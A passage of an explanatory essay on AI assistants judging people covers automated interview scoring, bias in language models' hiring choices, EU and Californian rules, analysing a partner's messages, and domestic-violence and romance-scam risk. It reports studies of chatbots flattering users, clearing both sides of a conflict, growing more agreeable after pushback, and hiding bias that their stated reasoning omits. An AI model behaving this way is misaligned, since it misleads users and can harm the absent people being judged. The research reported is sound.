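The table also suggests that an employer would learn little from the label "introvert". Extraversion is almost unrelated to performance overall, though it matters more in some jobs, such as sales. Software would also have to infer the trait correctly. If it rated conscientiousness as accurately as the program trained on interview transcripts rated personality (a correlation of 0.37), and the rating predicted performance only through the trait, the rating's correlation with performance would be 0.37 × 0.19, or about 0.07. An applicant the software rated above average would then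 have a 52% chance of being an above-average worker.

### Letting software score the interview

Software does better when researchers train it to score job skills directly. Josh Liff and colleagues (2024) tested such a system in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of the same skills, and of 0.24 with job performance in five organizations. The 0.24 isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table, because Liff and colleagues didn't correct it for the unreliability of performance ratings. The study is respectable evidence that software can score a well-designed interview, though several of the researchers had a commercial interest because they worked for the interview software company HireVue.

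Personality is harder to judge accurately. Louis Hickman and colleagues (2022) trained programs on recordings of mock interviews. The programs predicted interviewers' impressions of an applicant's personality better than they predicted the applicant's own answers to a personality questionnaire. They had mostly learned how people come across, including whatever misleads human interviewers.

Some systems' ratings also depend on things that have nothing to do with the applicant. In 2021 reporters from the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from the start-up Retorio that rated personality from short videos. An actress gave the same answers in different outfits, and her ratings changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf. Adding a bookshelf behind an applicant also changed the ratings.

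AI may be more helpful for conducting interviews than for judging them. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later than those interviewed by a human. This suggests that recruiters decide well when they have a consistent interview to read, though it doesn't show that AI should choose whom to hire.

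### Bias in language models' hiring choices

Experiments on bias usually give a model identical résumés under different names. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) did this with models that rank documents by how well they match a job description. Names common among white people did better in 85% of the tests, and women's names did better than men's in only 11%.

Chat models can show the opposite bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, the models showed little bias. They then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. With these additions, the models favored Black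 candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

So an employer can't tell from a model's reputation or explanations whether it is biased, or in which direction. A model that passes a simple test may still show bias once it has the details of a real vacancy. Clues other than the candidate's name can also matter. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race from the college a candidate attended, and in the dialect experiment, grammar alone was enough to produce bias.

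Karvonen and Marks found a fix. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and they located patterns in those numbers that corresponded to race and gender. When they neutralized these patterns while the model was working, the bias usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. A manager can't do this through a chat window, though an AI company could.

Models also show biases unrelated to race or gender. David Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between two candidates at a time and found that most of them favored the one listed first in the prompt. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang (2025) found that models prefer résumés they wrote themselves. In their simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

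Having a human make the final decision may not solve the problem. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people chose candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without the recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favored one group, people followed them up to 90% of the time.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

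The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work since February 2, 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the ban covers recruitment. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The ban may well apply if the manager uploads the interview video and asks whether the applicant was nervous. It doesn't apply if the manager pastes in the transcript instead, though words alone are hardly better evidence of how she felt. The ban probably doesn't cover Emotify either, since Emotify tests whether applicants can read other people's emotions and doesn't infer their own.

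The Act allows AI for filtering applications or evaluating candidates but treats it as *high-risk*, which brings duties. The company that provides the system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses the system must tell applicants about it and assign competent people to oversee it. A rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

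These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the agreement EU negotiators reached in May on the AI half of the Digital Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027. The ban on emotion inference has stayed in force.

General assistants are hard to classify under this scheme, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its provider intends it for, and a company that sells a general assistant may not intend it for hiring. But an employer that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can itself become the "provider" and take on the provider's duties, which few managers using a chat assistant could meet. There is an exception for minor preparatory tasks, such as putting a transcript into a standard format, but it doesn't apply if the system profiles people, for example by rating an applicant's reliability.

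### California's rules

California has two sets of rules on automated hiring. The first, in force since October 1, 2025, applies the state's discrimination law to any computational process that makes or "facilitates" an employment decision, so it can cover an assistant that only advises the manager. According to Epstein Becker Green, agencies investigating a complaint may consider whether anyone tested the system for bias. Holland & Hart's *California’s AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* (2026) adds that software companies may count as agents of the employer. Under the rules, tools that analyze tone of voice or facial expression may also discriminate, and a game or puzzle can count as a medical inquiry if it is likely to reveal a disability. That supports the ACLU's argument about Emotify.

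The second set, from the state's privacy agency, applies from January 1, 2027. It will require businesses to tell applicants more about automated hiring decisions and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. It applies only when the technology replaces human decision-making, so it probably covers a manager who rejects everybody the assistant rates below 3, but probably not one who reads the transcript and weighs the assistant's advice.

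### A transcript in a general assistant

Even if Kistler and Bhaumik win, the Fair Credit Reporting Act is unlikely to help the applicant whose interview transcript the manager pastes into a general assistant. The assistant has only what the manager gave it, so it is much closer to Eightfold's description of its product than to the one Kistler and Bhaumik give. That would change if the manager asked the assistant to search the web for information about the applicant and write a report on what it found.

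Whatever the law requires, some of the manager's questions are much better than others:

| The manager asks | Problem | A better question |
|---|---|---|
| Is she a team player? | It asks for a trait that one conversation can't establish | What did she say she did when a colleague disagreed with her? |
| Is she an introvert? | The answer would barely predict performance | Did she describe the client presentations this job involves? |
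| Did she seem nervous? | Most applicants are nervous, and the job isn't being interviewed | Did she answer each question, and which should I ask again? |
| Could she have ADHD? | It asks for a diagnosis, which she has no duty to share | Has she said whether she can meet the weekly deadlines? |
| Was she ill in 2023, when she wasn't working? | A gap has many causes, and illness is private | Does she have the experience we advertised for? |

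The applicant said "I" more often than "we", but that is poor evidence about how she works in a team. An interviewer who asks what somebody achieved should expect to hear "I", and an applicant who always says "we" may leave the manager unsure what she did herself. The assistant can point this out and quote the two places where this applicant described working with others.

A firm hiring a cashier has good reason to care about honesty, but the assistant can't detect it from a transcript, so a trait's relevance to the job isn't enough reason to assess it. The firm can check references and count the till instead. An applicant's manner can also be relevant. If the job is explaining insurance to customers, the assistant can reasonably assess whether an applicant explained a policy clearly, since that is a sample of the work. It should assess whether a customer would understand her and ignore whether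 she sounds like the firm's current employees.

A similar distinction applies to health. If the job involves night shifts, the manager can ask every applicant whether they can work nights. The assistant shouldn't guess from an applicant's remark about tiredness that they can't. If an applicant has said that she is autistic and would like the questions in writing, the assistant can help the manager arrange that, but it shouldn't predict from her autism how she would get on with colleagues.

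The assistant is most useful before the interview, when it can help the manager work out what the job requires, write one set of questions for all applicants, and describe what weak, adequate and strong answers would contain. After the interviews, the manager can delete names and colleges from the transcripts and paste each transcript into a separate conversation, so that no applicant benefits from being read first. The assistant can then find the passages that are relevant to each question, and the manager can score the answers before asking for the assistant's opinion.

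If the interview was only a friendly chat, the assistant can't infer the answers to questions nobody asked. It should tell the manager this and suggest having a second, shorter conversation about the work and asking the other finalists the same questions.

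## Analysing a partner's messages

People also ask assistants about partners they have lived with for years, whereas the manager has met the applicant only once. They usually have thousands of messages to choose from, and they want to know why a partner has gone quiet, whether an apology was sincere, or whether to leave.

### Couples who brought in an assistant

*ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, a 2025 article by the journalist Harrison Dupré, reports on more than a dozen people who said chatbots had played a key part in ending their relationships. It describes a recording of two married women arguing in a car. The driver asked ChatGPT aloud to analyze their problems as if "a million therapists" were weighing in. Her wife had asked her not to fight in front of their children, who were in the back, and ChatGPT called this request "avoidance through boundaries".

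Another woman's husband quoted ChatGPT to their marriage counselor when the counselor disagreed with him, and he never went back. In a third case, a man's wife had used ChatGPT to analyze him. When she broke an agreement about large purchases before their divorce, he angrily told ChatGPT, which called her behavior manipulative and calculating and encouraged him to take legal action. The next day his lawyer told him it was fine.

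These accounts are one-sided too. Nearly all the people interviewed were in the middle of a divorce, often with a custody battle, and they were mostly describing what an ex-partner had done. Harrison Dupré acknowledges that some of the relationships may have been bad and that the advice to leave may have been sound. Couples who got on better after consulting ChatGPT would not have been in the article. The article can't show how often assistants damage relationships, or whether these marriages would have survived without them. The recording is better evidence than the recollections, and the man with the lawyer is fairly credible because he was describing his own mistake.

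Other people have found assistants useful. The Michigan Public journalist who uploaded an argument with her boyfriend later pasted in a text from him, saying that she accused him of not listening before he had a chance to listen. This time she asked, "What's missing on my end?" She found the answer accurate. He had been making her dinner when she worked late and setting aside his own work to talk to her. Faith Drew, a family therapist she consulted, recommends a similar question: "What is my role in the conflict?" This question suits an assistant because the user can check the answer against her own memory.

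### Ten messages chosen on a bad night

Suppose a man sends his girlfriend 3,000 messages in a year. If he is a considerate partner, 30 of them (1%) are cold, compared with 300 (10%) if he is habitually unkind. After a quarrel, she picks out ten cold messages and asks an assistant what she can infer about him from them.

She could have found ten cold messages whether he is kind or unkind. If she would have picked much the same ones either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the messages are no evidence of which he is. If the chance that he is unkind was 20% before she pasted them in, it is still 20%.

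Ten messages picked at random would be far more informative, even if only two of them were cold:

(0.10² × 0.90⁸) / (0.01² × 0.99⁸) ≈ 47

A likelihood ratio of 47 would raise the 20% to about 92%, so two cold messages in a random ten can be strong evidence. For real messages, 47 is too high, because cold ones tend to cluster in bad weeks. If she chose the messages herself, even ten cold ones out of ten can be worthless as evidence. Pasting in twenty wouldn't fix this, since a considerate partner also sends 30 cold messages a year, which is enough for her to pick twenty.

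Selection mostly destroys evidence about how often something happens, and does less damage to evidence of things a decent partner never does. A considerate man may have sent 30 curt replies, but he probably hasn't sent any threats, so a single threat matters however she chose it. An unkind man's ten coldest messages would probably also be nastier than a considerate man's, so the likelihood ratio would be somewhat above 1.

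Her own messages matter too. His reply "I can't do this right now" sounds cold on its own, but less so if she had written to him fourteen times in the past hour. Pasting in the whole conversation would help, though the assistant still wouldn't know what had happened between them in person.

Unlike the assistant, the girlfriend has known her partner for years. If she says he is like this every week, she is telling the assistant how often it happens, which the ten messages can't show. Her memory may also be selective on a bad night, but the assistant shouldn't assume she is wrong about her own relationship. It can ask how she chose the messages and what an ordinary week is like.

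### How often assistants take the user's side

Even a one-sided account can show that the person telling it is at fault. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the 11 models affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of these cases. The Reddit users had read the same one-sided stories, so missing information doesn't fully explain the models' answers.

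Cheng and colleagues also tested how such answers affect people. Their 2025 preprint reported two experiments, and the journal version added a third, for 2,405 participants in all. In two of the three, participants imagined being in a conflict in which most people would have judged them wrong. In the other, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that tended to affirm what they had done or one that didn't.

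| | Imagined conflicts | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people felt "in the right" | 62% and 43% higher with the sycophantic AI | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

For the real conflicts, the shift was about one point on a seven-point scale for feeling in the right and half a point for willingness to repair the relationship, which is a large shift for one short conversation. Participants were also asked to write to the other person. Of those who had received the critical response, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one.

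The study had no neutral comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers had tried neutral responses, but readers often took them as approval. An assistant that avoids judging the user may therefore still seem to take the user's side. The researchers also could not know who had been at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have felt more in the right because they were in the right, and a person whose partner treats them badly may already be apologizing too much.

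### Whether newer models still do it

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four chatbots in April and May 2026 through the apps that ordinary people use. They took 1,000 Reddit conflicts in which the community had judged that the poster was not at fault, and paired each with a version told by the other side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother describes a much-needed night out with coworkers. A chatbot that tells both of them they did nothing wrong is agreeing with whoever is asking.

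The middle column of the table shows how often each chatbot cleared both sides. The last column shows what this implies for a user the chatbot has cleared, assuming exactly one side is at fault and the user had an even chance of being in the right.

| Chatbot | Cleared both sides | Chance that a cleared user is in the right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | at most 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | at most 72% |
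| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | at most 70% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | at most 69% |

If a chatbot clears both sides in 45% of conflicts, it clears the guilty side at least 45% of the time. Even if it always clears the innocent side, the likelihood ratio of "you did nothing wrong" is at most 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2.

The test was harsh in that the chatbots had to give a verdict without any explanation, so they couldn't say that both people were partly to blame or that they needed to hear from the mother. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. But Klem and Peters also found that earlier research may have underestimated how often some chatbots clear both sides. Most researchers test models through developer interfaces, where ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides only 20% of the time. DeepSeek was the exception, at 82% through the developer interface and 43% in the app.

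Users can run the same test themselves. The girlfriend can retell the quarrel as her boyfriend would and paste that version into a new conversation. If the assistant now sides with him, its first verdict was very weak evidence of who was right.

Users who push back also seem to get more agreeable answers. Anthropic found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, more than on any other subject. Across all kinds of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash 2,400 requests for romantic advice and followed each answer with a short question such as "Are you sure?" The models were more likely to accept the user's premises and moral position in their second answer, although the increase for moral position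 was much smaller in Gemini.

An assistant can become more certain of its explanation even when the user doesn't disagree with it. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, presented eight models with 604 ambiguous social encounters and asked for explanations four times without adding any facts. The models' explanations became more certain over the conversation, and were more certain than when the researchers asked the final question straight away, so the conversation itself seems to have increased the certainty. If the simulated user mentioned symptoms of depression, the share of negative explanations in the first answer rose from 30% to 39%. These were freely downloadable models, some of them old and small, so the popular assistants may behave differently. Still, a person who feels low and asks about the same message five times in an evening should be wary if the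 fifth answer sounds surer than the first.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) took stories that ended with the narrator asking whether they were at fault, and changed the ending to "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models tested then tended to blame the narrator, where they had previously blamed nobody. They seem to have treated confidence as a sign of guilt, which is unfair to a person who really did nothing wrong. Making an assistant tougher on its users can therefore lead it to blame them unfairly. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to be less sycophantic, reports excessive criticism alongside sycophancy because reducing one can increase the other.

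### Diagnosing someone who isn't there

Words such as "avoidant" and "narcissistic" make a claim about someone's character sound like an expert's finding. "Avoidant" is particularly confusing because it has two meanings. In research on relationships, it describes people who are uncomfortable with closeness and keep others at a distance. Psychiatrists also diagnose avoidant personality disorder, but people with it typically want closeness and stay away because they fear rejection. A user who reads that her boyfriend is avoidant may not know which meaning applies, and the two call for quite different treatment. Even ordinary personality traits are hard to infer from someone's writing.

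Psychiatrists have their own rule about such judgments, which dates from a scandal. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the job. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016) reports that only 2,417 replied, of whom 1,189 called him unfit, 657 fit, and 571 said they didn't know enough about him. The magazine announced on its cover that 1,189 psychiatrists considered him unfit, without mentioning that this was under 10% of those asked. It also printed 38 pages of comments, including "paranoid" and "dangerous lunatic", without explaining how it had chosen them. Goldwater sued for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages.

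In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted a rule now called the Goldwater Rule. Under it, psychiatrists may discuss mental health in general, but it is unethical to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have proper authorization to speak.

Critics reply that experts routinely diagnose people they have never met. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* points out that insurance companies do it from written records, and that expert witnesses do it in malpractice cases after a suicide. Interviews also have weaknesses, because patients leave things out and try to make a good impression. *The Goldwater Rule* (Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam, 2017) adds that reports from people who know someone well can be valid evidence, and that experts may occasionally have a "duty to inform" the public.

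An assistant should avoid diagnosing a partner from his messages because it lacks the evidence that could replace an examination. The lack of an examination is a weaker reason, since the critics are probably right that an interview isn't always necessary. According to Emory University (2017), Lilienfeld said that an expert can often do without one "if you compile other valid sources of information", such as interviews with family and friends. An expert can compare those sources and notice where they conflict. The assistant has only one source, a user who is upset with the man and chose which messages to show. He also isn't a public figure, so a need to inform the public can't justify a diagnosis.

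A diagnosis can also be impossible to disprove. If a man is called avoidant, going quiet can be read as avoidance, and so can asking to talk about it tomorrow, as happened to the woman in the car when she asked not to argue in front of the children. Once every response counts as a symptom, his behavior is no longer evidence for or against the diagnosis. A description such as "He changed the subject three times" leaves him room to explain. If he has told his girlfriend that he has a diagnosis, the assistant can still help her understand it.

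### Why people need to talk about their partners

An assistant should be willing to discuss people who aren't present, even though refusing would avoid all these problems. Thinking about the people close to us is a normal part of living with them, and it often benefits them. A man who realises that his wife is short with him because her mother is ill will be kinder to her. She sent him the messages, so he is entitled to wonder what they mean, and EU data protection law does not apply to purely private use of this kind.

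Some users also have nobody else to ask. Anthropic reports that people have told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Only 22% of those seeking personal guidance mentioned having sought other support, although many of the rest may have had some without mentioning it. Refusal would do the most harm to someone whose partner has cut her off from her friends and insists that all couples read each other's messages, because she needs somebody to tell her that not all couples do.

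But thinking about a partner has limits. *ASIDE* (2026) cites 25 experiments in which people understood someone better after getting that person's own view, but not after trying to imagine it. An assistant that offers five theories about the boyfriend's silence is helping the user imagine his view. Helping her ask him would usually be more useful, unless he might react violently.

### A weak answer and a better one

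Suppose the girlfriend pastes in ten of her boyfriend's messages from the past two weeks, including "can we not do this tonight" and "busy, talk later". She writes that he goes cold whenever she mentions moving in together, and asks whether he is avoidant and whether she should end it. A weak answer might be:

> I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting. You're describing a classic avoidant pattern, where he withdraws when you ask for closeness. Your needs are completely valid. You deserve someone who is excited to build a life with you, and it may be time to ask whether he can ever be that person.

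This is warm and well written, and much of it may be true. But it takes ten messages that she picked as typical of him, adds a label, and suggests that he may never change. It doesn't mention any reason he might have. Everything before the last sentence points to the same conclusion, so the "may be" in that sentence doesn't leave the question open.

A better answer might be:

> Four times in these messages, he puts off talking about moving in, and he doesn't say why. He might have doubts about the relationship, be worried about money, or just hate discussing this by text. I can't tell which, and I can't see what you wrote to him. You could ask when you're together: "I've noticed we never get to talk about moving in. What worries you about it?" If he keeps avoiding the subject, you can decide how long you're willing to wait without knowing why he avoids it. Is he like this about other things,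 and are you ever afraid of how he'll react?

The first sentence describes what he did, which she can check by counting the messages. The explanations include the unwelcome possibility that he has doubts, because leaving it out would mislead her, even if it was meant kindly. The suggested question gives him a chance to answer for himself. The last question matters because asking him directly could be bad advice if she is afraid of him.

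The better answer also separates the question of whether he is avoidant from the question of whether to leave. She thought the first would settle the second, but she doesn't need a diagnosis to decide. If she wants to live with someone and he won't discuss it after several honest attempts, she can end the relationship even if he is healthy and has treated her well. If she stays, what he has told her about his worries will be more useful than knowing his attachment style.

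## Warning a user about violence or fraud

Suppose the girlfriend answers that she is sometimes afraid of her boyfriend, and that in March he put his hands around her throat and squeezed. This is about the strongest case for drawing conclusions from behavior. The assistant no longer has to interpret his tone, because she has described something he did, and researchers have studied what tends to follow such acts. The possible harm is also much worse than a disappointing relationship.

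### The Danger Assessment

Jacquelyn Campbell, a nursing researcher, developed the Danger Assessment in 1985 to help abused women estimate the risk that a partner will kill them. The woman marks on a calendar when he beat her in the past year and rates how bad each incident was. She then answers a list of yes-or-no questions. Campbell, Webster and colleagues, in *Assessing Risk Factors for Intimate Partner Homicide*, print the original 15, which include:

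- Has the violence become more frequent or more severe?
- Does he ever try to choke you?
- Is there a gun in the house?
- Does he threaten to kill you, or do you believe he is capable of it?
- Does he control most or all of your daily activities?

The current version has 20 questions, which also cover stalking, his unemployment, and whether she has left him after they lived together. Her score falls into one of four levels, from "variable danger" to "extreme danger".

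None of the questions is about how he writes or what kind of person he is. They apply only when he has already hurt her, so they can't be used to assess the man from the dating app, who has only been curt. Campbell designed them for women abused by men, and the scores may mean little for anyone else.

### What the killings had in common

The main evidence comes from a *case-control study*, which compares the pasts of people who suffered an outcome with the pasts of people who did not. In *Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships* (2003), Campbell, Webster and colleagues studied 220 women in 11 American cities whose partners or former partners had abused and then killed them. They interviewed a relative or friend of each woman and compared the answers with those of 343 women from the same cities who had been abused but not killed.

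After adjustment for other differences, a woman's odds of being killed were about five times as high if the man had access to a gun, and four times as high if he had previously threatened her with a weapon. They were about nine times as high if he was highly controlling and they had separated after living together, though this fell to four times once the researchers accounted for threats and stalking.

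Given the finding on separation, an assistant could put a woman in danger by telling her to leave a violent, controlling man tonight, though the same advice carries little risk if her boyfriend just won't discuss moving in. Some women leave because the violence is getting worse, so leaving may not cause all of the extra risk, and staying is dangerous too. The safest advice is to plan the departure with expert help and not announce it during an argument.

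*Non-fatal strangulation is an important risk factor for homicide of women* (Glass, Laughon and colleagues, 2008) used data from the same project and found that 43% of the women who were killed had previously been strangled by the man, compared with 10% of the abused women in the comparison group, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Strangulation often leaves little visible injury but can damage an artery and cause a stroke, so an assistant should suggest that the girlfriend see a doctor even if she has no marks on her neck.

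The comparison has weaknesses. A sister may not have known about an earlier strangling, or may remember warning signs more readily after a murder. The researchers also excluded 13 abused women who thought their worst injuries could have killed them, which made the two groups look more different. Glass and colleagues cite a Chicago study in which women who were killed were no more likely to have been strangled before than other abused women. But researchers recruited those other women in hospitals and clinics, and nearly half had been strangled or choked in the past year, so they may have been in unusually violent relationships. The study still found that 4.8% of strangling incidents were fatal, compared with 1.0% of other violent incidents.

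An assistant also can't multiply the risk factors together. In Campbell and colleagues' full analysis, strangulation no longer predicted killing once they accounted for threats and other factors, because the same men tend to do several of these things.

### How many alarms are false

In the original study, 83% of the women who were killed had scored 4 or more on the 15 questions, but so had almost 40% of those who weren't. Campbell and colleagues warn judges that more than a third of the women in the study who scored 4 or more were not murdered, but that share is so low only because the researchers deliberately included so many murders. If 100 of every 100,000 abused women are killed in a year (an invented figure), 83 of them would score 4 or more, and so would almost 40,000 of the others. More than 99% of the women with that score would not be murdered.

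A better test is to score women first and then see what happens to them. Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2005) did this in *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study* with women who had sought protection orders, called the police or gone to shelters, among others. They interviewed 782 of the women again six months to a year later. The table covers those who had taken the Danger Assessment.

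| Danger level | Assaulted again | Severely assaulted | Went into hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | 16% | 3% | 7% |
| Increased | 29% | 16% | 29% |
| Severe | 38% | 24% | 28% |
| Extreme | 44% | about 30% | 41% |

More than half of the women at the highest level weren't assaulted again. Some of these cases may be successes rather than false alarms, because many of the women went into hiding, which can prevent an attack. When Roehl and colleagues accounted for such protective steps, the predictions looked somewhat more accurate but were still far from precise.

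Researchers often summarize accuracy as the chance that a woman who was later attacked had a higher score than one who wasn't. A useless test would get 50%. *Risk Assessment Instruments for Intimate Partner Femicide* (Garcia-Vergara, Almeda and colleagues, 2022) reports 92% for the current Danger Assessment in a 2009 study, but only about 70% in a later study of near-fatal violence. In one analysis from the later study, 20% of the women flagged as high-risk went on to suffer such violence, but so did about 11% of those who weren't flagged, so a low score doesn't mean that a woman is safe.

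The latest validations, from 2024, fall between the two. *Risk for Severe Intimate Partner Violence in Nairobi's Informal Settlements* found 73% to 78%, depending on the scoring. *Assessing risk for severe domestic violence and related homicides perpetrated by partners* found 80% for a version adapted for India, but tested it on only 150 women. For comparison, van der Put, Gubbels and Assink (2019) found an average of 65% across 39 tools for assessing domestic violence.

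A woman's sense of danger is also informative. In Roehl and colleagues' study it was the second-best predictor overall, and in India it scored 74%. But almost half of the murdered women in Campbell's research hadn't recognized how much danger they were in. An assistant should take a woman's fear seriously, but it shouldn't assume she is safe because she isn't afraid.

### Why a small risk can justify a plan

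With the invented rate of 100 killings per 100,000 abused women, the girlfriend's account of being strangled would raise the probability that her boyfriend will kill her within a year from 0.1% to about 0.43%. He almost certainly won't, but a safety plan can still be worth making. Suppose that her death would be 10,000 times as bad as the trouble of making a plan, and that a plan would prevent one such death in ten. If he would otherwise kill her, the expected benefit of a plan is 1,000 times the trouble of making it, so a plan is worth making when the probability that he will kill her is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Her risk is about four times that, and this calculation leaves out the nonfatal injuries that a plan might also prevent.

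A judge deciding whether to jail him until his trial has a higher threshold. If jail would certainly prevent the killing, but jailing a man who wouldn't kill her is 300 times as burdensome as a safety plan, the threshold is 300/10,300, or about 3%. A 0.43% chance therefore justifies the plan but not jail. Roehl and colleagues make a similar point about choosing a test's cutoff. Counting everyone from "increased danger" upward as high-risk caught 92% of the women who were assaulted again but also flagged 78% of those who weren't. An advocate who wants to warn every woman at risk may accept that, while a judge also has to consider the man's rights. The man in this case can still be punished for the strangling, which doesn't require a prediction.

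The assistant should be plain about what he did. Avoiding a verdict on his character doesn't mean treating strangulation as a communication problem. A good answer might be:

> You're describing strangulation. It can cause serious injury even when it leaves no mark, so I urge you to see a doctor, and to call emergency services if you have trouble breathing or swallowing. Women whose partners have strangled them are also more likely to be killed by them later. I can't tell you what he will do, but a domestic violence advocate can help you plan for your safety, whether you stay or leave. If you're thinking of leaving, it's safer to make the plan before you tell him. Could he see this conversation?

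This answer could save her life if she has told the truth. If she has exaggerated, it does him very little harm because nobody else has heard the accusation, and she has only made a plan she didn't need.

### How assistants answer people who describe abuse

Expressing sympathy is the easier part of warning a user. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs in Response to High-Risk Mental Health* (2025) tested six models on prompts that included a message from a woman who had bruises after fights with her husband and said he thought she was overreacting. Gemini told her that the bruises were serious and that she should prioritize her safety. Across the study's prompts, ChatGPT expressed empathy in every response, while Llama did so in about a third.

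Practical advice is harder to get right. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), experts rated answers to real survivors' questions about abuse through phones and online accounts. The answers came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two systems built for victims of partner violence. According to *Same violence, different answer* (2026), the experts found that most of the answers were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, and that 60% lacked critical safety warnings. For example, a woman who finds a tracking app on her phone may want to delete it immediately, but her partner could notice that it is gone and realize she found it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are now old, and newer models may do better.

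A chatbot built for victims isn't necessarily safe to use. *Same violence, different answer* also cites a review in which 16 of 36 domestic violence chatbots had no privacy policy. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) warns that models may have learned from internet text to take victims more or less seriously depending on their gender. A man who says his wife hit him should get the same help with his safety as a woman would, even though the Danger Assessment wasn't designed for him.

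In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, a chatbot covered 95% of the items in a partner violence assessment, though this doesn't show that it could predict violence. There is some evidence that digital safety planning helps. *Help, near and far* reviews studies of myPlan, an app that helps abused women make and update a safety plan. One study found that the app reduced suicide risk and improved decision-making. A three-month study of a Kenyan version found that women were better prepared, but no less depressed. An assistant could direct users to such a tool instead of inventing a plan.

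### When an online partner asks for money

Romance fraud also follows a pattern. In PYMNTS's *FTC Sounds Alarm as Imposter Scams Steal $3.5 Billion*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains that scammers build a relationship over time until "one day, the conversation turns to money", then offer to help the victim invest.

Hays Post (2026), a local news site, reprinted an FTC alert that put reported losses to romance scams in 2025 at "$1.48 million", up 22% on the year before. "Million" must be a misprint for "billion", because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives FTC data showing losses of over $1.16 billion in the first nine months of the year. The alert also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, which is probably the median, because averages are much higher. Between July and September, about 11,200 people reported losing $398 million,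 an average of roughly $35,500 each, although the median was $2,218. Many victims never report their losses, so the true total is larger.

The early stages of a romance scam are hard to tell from ordinary courtship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the people who write to a user for weeks without meeting her are scammers. If 90% of scammers and 45% of honest people are very affectionate, affection raises the probability of a scam only to about 10%. But if 60% of scammers and 1% of honest people offer to invest her money, such an offer raises it from 5% to 76%. At that point the assistant should say directly that this looks like a common scam, although by then she may be in love with him.

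This may help explain a result in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims, and tested popular safety filters on the conversations scammers use to build trust before they propose an investment. The filters detected none of these conversations. A message asking how somebody slept contains little that a filter for harmful content would detect.

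An assistant that sees the whole conversation should have a better chance of recognizing a scam. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for the messaging app Line that uses a seven-stage theory of romance scams to identify the stage a conversation has reached. The chatbot then explains the stage and gives advice. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, 2026) reports tests of models on real scams of many kinds. Larger models generally did better, and general language models recognized unfamiliar types of scam better than models trained specifically to detect scams.

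It is less clear how often assistants would wrongly accuse an honest admirer. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) found no established public test for scams that develop over many messages, so it introduced one. The test covers eight types of scam, including romance scams, and also contains harmless conversations, which are needed to measure false alarms.

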